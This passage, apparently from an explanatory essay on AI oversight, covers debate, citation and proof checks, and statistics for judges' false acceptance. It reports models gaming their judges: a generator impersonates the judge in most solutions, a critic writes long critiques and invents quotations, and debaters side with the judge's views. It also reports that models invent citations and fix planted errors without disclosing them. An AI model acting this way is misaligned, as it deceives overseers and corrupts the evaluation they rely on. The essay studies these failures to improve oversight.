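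Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. This behaviour did not develop with a critic. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed close to that peak. A model trained on the correct answers peaked at 77.3%. The stability may matter more than the extra two points, since a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

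The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. They also told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning outweighed this instruction, and the critic rarely conceded late in training. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic often invented quotations and errors, and the judge tended to believe it. Letting the generator reply improved this weaker judge's verdicts, even though the generator also resorted to capital letters and accusations. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful for training with a weak judge than Elasky and colleagues found them for labelling.

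Another experiment suggests how much a judge's lack of skill limits debate. The researchers gave a critic the correct labels and rewarded it for identifying which solutions were right, and it learned to do this accurately. When they rewarded it instead for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic can correctly identify a wrong solution and still fail to persuade a judge who can't follow the reason. All of these problems had definite answers, and a judge may find persuasive nonsense harder to reject where the answers are less clear.

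### When both debaters believe the same falsehood

Suppose both debaters learned from the misprinted guidebook that the bridge opened in 1873. If they choose their own answers, they both say 1873 and have nothing to dispute. Prover-estimator debate has the same problem in practice, because an estimator that has learned the wrong date will give it a high probability. Debaters are often copies of one model, and even different models share many of their errors.

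A developer can force a disagreement by assigning one debater the correct answer, 1883, which it must then defend while believing it to be false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied how well models argue against their own beliefs, using 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. To measure beliefs, they asked four models each question five times and again in different words, and discarded questions on which any model's answer changed with the wording. The models then debated both sides of each question before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

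All four models won more often when arguing for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model without knowing which side that model believed, it more often preferred the arguments for the other side. It found them clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and examples. A judge who chose the better-written argument would therefore often have chosen the side the debater thought was wrong.

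The researchers take the first result as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs. It chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were debating, so a debater on that side would usually win regardless of how well it argued. Even if belief makes a model more persuasive, this helps the judge reach the right answer only when the belief is true. A model that wrongly believed the bridge opened in 1873 would have the same advantage, as the researchers recognise.

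If debaters can choose their sides, they may try to win by defending what the judge already believes, whether or not it is true. When the researchers told a model that the judge held views opposed to its own, the model often switched to the side the judge would favour. The debaters' confidence is also a poor guide to the truth, because models on both sides tend to become more confident of winning as they argue.

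Forced disagreement can still expose a false belief that conflicts with something else the models have learned. The debater assigned 1883 might point out that many pages put the fiftieth anniversary in 1933. If nothing the models have learned conflicts with 1873, the debater can only invent reasons, which a careful judge should reject. The developer would do better to give that debater access to the town's records, so that it has evidence to show the judge.

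## Checks that use evidence from outside the text

A check is external if its result depends on something the generator's wording cannot change, such as a document, a running program, a proof checker or a later event. The town's records can settle when the bridge opened because nothing Anna or a debater writes can alter them. Another model's opinion of the answer is not an external check, because it depends on how the answer reads and on what that model has learned.

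Most external checks also rely on the judgment of a person or a model to find the right document, translate an argument into logic, or decide whether a prediction came true. The checks often fail at that step.

### Source checking

A source check retrieves the document that an answer cites and compares it with the claim. It can show whether the document exists and supports the claim, but not whether the document is right, so Anna's date would pass if she cited the misprinted guidebook.

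Judges need the real citation data to rate how verifiable an answer is. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) had language models rate medical answers without that data. Their agreement was slightly below chance, at −0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. They rated whether the text looked well referenced instead of whether the references were real.

Automatic lookups can also be unreliable. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a lookup program agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. It could not distinguish invented citations from real ones missing from its databases, or determine whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers therefore had a model with web search re-examine the 31,980 citations that the program had not confirmed. They accepted the confirmed citations without review, which had worked on earlier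 data but failed on this data.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes checking case citations in court filings as largely manual and time-consuming, especially when the cited case does not exist. The paper also warns that cheaper drafting will probably lead to more filings, so the amount of checking could grow even if models invent fewer cases.

A source may also be out of date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced, using 48 replacements from the official index of internet standards. Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and usually a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup would have caught them all.

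The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 outdated standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught:

| Judge | No record | Record lists the standard as in force | Same record, labelled an unverified note | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
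| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with none, and usually accepted the outdated citation without comment. This also happened when the record stated, truthfully, that it contained no replacement. A second random set of deletions gave similar results. Trusting an official-looking record is defensible, and Shah and colleagues do not know why the judges did so. With the warning, three judges caught most of the outdated citations that the incomplete record had made them miss, but false alarms also returned about standards that a newer document had updated without replacing. GPT-5.5 raised none of these false alarms with the record alone and 8 out of 48 with the warning.

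The judges' reasons mattered as much as their verdicts. When an answer correctly cited the newer standard, three of the judges still objected about two times in five, but never about whether the standard was current. The wording of the questions may have prompted these objections. In a pilot study, an older model, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 of 48 outdated citations but also flagged 43 of 48 answers that cited the same documents when they were still current. It was objecting to old documents without comparing dates, which its catch rate alone would not have shown.

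An answer can be false even if every source is real, current and correctly quoted. Suppose one report places a police officer at the start of an attack and another reports his death. Both can be true without showing that he was the first to die. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that models often fill in such missing connections and treat them as established. Across 1,090 rumours about six news events, twelve of fourteen models accepted the unsupported claim more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% after a majority vote or a review of the same evidence. Some rumours turn out to be true, so these figures measure unsupported belief rather than false belief.

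A source check therefore has to cover the connections between facts as well as the facts. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim. Showing its assessment to four models made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. The monitor suits claims about one fact, such as a number or name, but it may flag a sound conclusion that depends on two posts.

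### Execution and formal proof

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs tried. A wrong program can still pass every test its judges devise, as happened in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. More tests help, but they can't cover every input, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible 100-byte inputs.

A formal proof can cover all of them at once. It is an argument written in a language so exact that a program, the proof checker, can verify each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that models are well suited to writing such proofs because it does not matter if they hallucinate. The checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks.

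Models normally reason in ordinary language, which a proof checker can't process. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o translate 10,830 chains of reasoning by ten models into formal logic. An automated theorem prover then tested whether each step followed from the premises, and whether the valid steps together proved the conclusion.

This exposed faulty logic behind correct answers. In one problem, a model had to decide whether it followed that Fiona is not big, but it showed instead that Anne is big and reached the right answer by accident. In another, a model completed its argument with the premise "Sally is a gorpus", which the problem did not support. Even on a simple set of problems, ordinary chat models often lacked a valid proof, although they gave about as many right answers as reasoning models, so a developer who checked only the answers would have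 missed the difference.

The prover also judged individual steps better than GPT-4o did. On everyday-language problems, it had a macro-F1 of 84%, averaged over three kinds of step (those the premises prove, refute or leave open). GPT-4o scored 45% when asked to judge the steps directly.

But translation often failed on problems in everyday language. The method could not analyse 31.92% of the chains about these problems, compared with about 1% of those about problems in simpler, artificial language. GPT-4o sometimes dropped a fact or translated "either a plant or an animal" in a way that allowed both. When the prover's result contradicted the known answer, the program tried a new translation, up to three attempts in all. A developer without known answers could not make this comparison, and might mistake a bad translation for bad reasoning. A prover also cannot test the premises. Anna's calculations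 would pass because they follow from her opening year.

Software is easier to check this way because a program is already written in an exact language. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported proofs, produced with the company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run software on huge numbers of varied inputs to look for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that for any input under 64 MB, the tested program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The project took a few weeks, and a checker called Rocq verified the proofs.

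Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is too much text for anyone to review by reading. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

A proof guarantees only the stated property. The libraries' proofs assume a single-threaded program on a modelled processor and operating system, with a fixed amount of memory. They do not rule out other bugs, so a function could return the wrong result without crashing and still satisfy the property.

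A specification can easily omit a necessary requirement. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the developer also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that choosing the right properties and assumptions has become the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. They work for a verification company, but other accounts support their view. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that people spent most of their time making Claude's definitions readable enough to check.

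People can also overestimate how much of a system a proof covers. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines a bug in a system whose makers had announced a project to verify all its core components. The proofs had established strong security properties for only some parts of the system.

When a trusted statement of a theorem already exists, a program can check that a proof proves that statement. After Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used such a program to confirm that the proved theorem matched the version in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) recommends keeping theorem statements in a separate folder and comparing every finished proof with them. This prevents a model from proving something easier than the developer asked for, but someone still has to decide whether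 the statement expresses what they want to know.

### Observed outcomes

Some claims can be checked by waiting. If a model forecasts an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, the weather will not depend on how well it argued. Scoring forecasts by their squared error, as the Brier score does, also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

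The last term is the same for every forecast, so the penalty is lowest when q equals p, and a forecaster can't reduce it by sounding more certain.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster was right to be 80% sure. Suppose that events to which a model gives 80% actually happen 70% of the time. A test that misclassifies 5% of well-calibrated forecasters needs about 110 independent results to have an 80% chance of detecting this model's overconfidence. If the forecasts concern events five years away, the developer will have replaced the model before the results arrive.

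Scientific claims can be checked by repeating the experiment. This can take months, and the result is strong evidence only if the repeat does not share the original's faults. For example, two laboratories that use the same faulty thermometer can agree on the wrong temperature.

An outcome is not independent evidence about an answer if the answer can influence it. A persuasive forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. Acting on an answer can also prevent people from observing the outcome that would test it. If a bank rejects every loan applicant whom a model classifies as risky, it never learns which of them would have repaid.

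Even when experts can check a claim right away, there may be too few of them to check every claim. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic's model produced 23,019 possible security flaws in open-source projects. By May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 90.8% of them. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. If those are equally reliable, about 1,940 are false, and nobody can tell which ones from the list alone.

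### Measuring the overseer

When outside evidence is impractical to obtain for every answer, a developer can use it to test the judge instead. The developer takes questions with known answers, mixes in wrong answers that read as well as the right ones, and records how often the judge accepts each kind. The share of wrong answers accepted is the judge's false acceptance rate.

The rate doesn't show how many of the answers that pass are wrong, because that also depends on how many wrong answers the judge receives. Write e for the share of answers that are wrong, f for the false acceptance rate, and s for the share of right answers that pass. The share of passed answers that are wrong is

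e·f / (e·f + (1 − e)·s)

A judge that passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would produce these results from 1,000 answers:

| Wrong answers received | Wrong answers passed | Right answers passed | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| 500 | 200 | 475 | 29.6% |
| 800 | 320 | 190 | 62.7% |

The judge is equally good in every row. A developer who tests it on easy questions, where the generator is usually right, may find that fewer than one in twenty passed answers is wrong. On harder questions, where the generator is wrong half the time, nearly one in three passed answers is wrong.

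The same problem affects reports of how judges go wrong. *SLMJury* (2026) found that its three best judges made 60% to 65% of their mistakes by accepting wrong answers. Accepting wrong answers accounts for 47% of the judge's mistakes in the table's first row (40 of 85) and 89% in the second (200 of 225), so a developer needs f and s separately.

With both rates, one can also correct a judge's estimate of a generator's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. In the notation above, it is

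estimated accuracy = (share of all answers passed − f) / (s − f)

In the second row, the judge passes 67.5% of the answers, and the formula gives (0.675 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 50%, the true accuracy. Without the correction, an improvement in accuracy from 50% to 90% would look like a rise from 67.5% to 89.5%, or 22 points instead of 40.

The correction is less precise when a judge passes right and wrong answers at similar rates. In the study by Cai and colleagues, judges reading plain explanations passed about 87% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a difference (s − f) of only 0.17. An error of 2 percentage points in the overall pass rate would then move the estimate by about 12 points. The two rates are also estimated from labelled answers, and Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If a better judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and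 the generator is right half the time, 100 right and 100 wrong labelled answers still give a 95% confidence interval about 18 points wide for the generator's accuracy. This is true even if the judge grades a huge number of other answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same two rates to adjust the threshold when testing whether a model's failure rate is acceptably low.

The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the judge will meet. Changing only one date in Anna's history would create a contradiction that a judge could find without knowing anything about bridges. A fair test would change the opening year and recalculate everything that depends on it. Wrong answers that the generator gave on its own are better still, because Tsui found that models seldom catch these natural errors.

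A text with a planted error may contain others. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 cases in which a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the planted error. None was clearly a false alarm. In 22 cases, the judge had found a different, real error; two were mistakes in the labels, and one was unclear. Without this review, the judge would have seemed less accurate than it was.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a judge noticed an error because its conclusion avoids it. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) had eight models write court rulings from material in which a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. The error appeared in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), but the models openly corrected it only 9% of the time, or 25% when the prompt stated their duty to do so. The models had access to the correct record, though some may have remembered the real case instead of checking. When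 a ruling avoids an error without mentioning it, readers don't learn that the lawyer's work is unreliable.

Small tests can be misleading even when a judge gets everything right. If it catches all of n planted errors, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A developer therefore needs about 300 planted errors, all caught, to show that the rate is below 1%.

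### Questions without an external check

All of these measurements need questions that people can already answer, which Lee and colleagues state as an assumption of their method. The correction works even if the new questions are harder for the generator, as long as the judge's acceptance rate for right answers and its acceptance rate for wrong answers both stay the same. A judge may well accept more wrong answers in subjects where it is less capable. An overseer without known answers would see no sign of this change, as with the silent failures of unsupervised methods.

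For some claims, there is nothing to look up, run or prove. There may be no surviving document that shows why a town built its bridge where it did. A summary of a thousand-page file can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by what it leaves out, and nobody has formally defined a fair impression. The decisive outcome of a plan to store nuclear waste safely for a thousand years will come too late to help anyone choose a plan.

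Claims that something is absent are especially hard to check. An auditor can confirm each security flaw a model reports, but that doesn't show whether the model missed any. A proof can rule out one kind of flaw, if someone has thought to define it. Planting flaws in the software gives an estimate of how many the model misses, but only for flaws like those the auditor knew how to plant.
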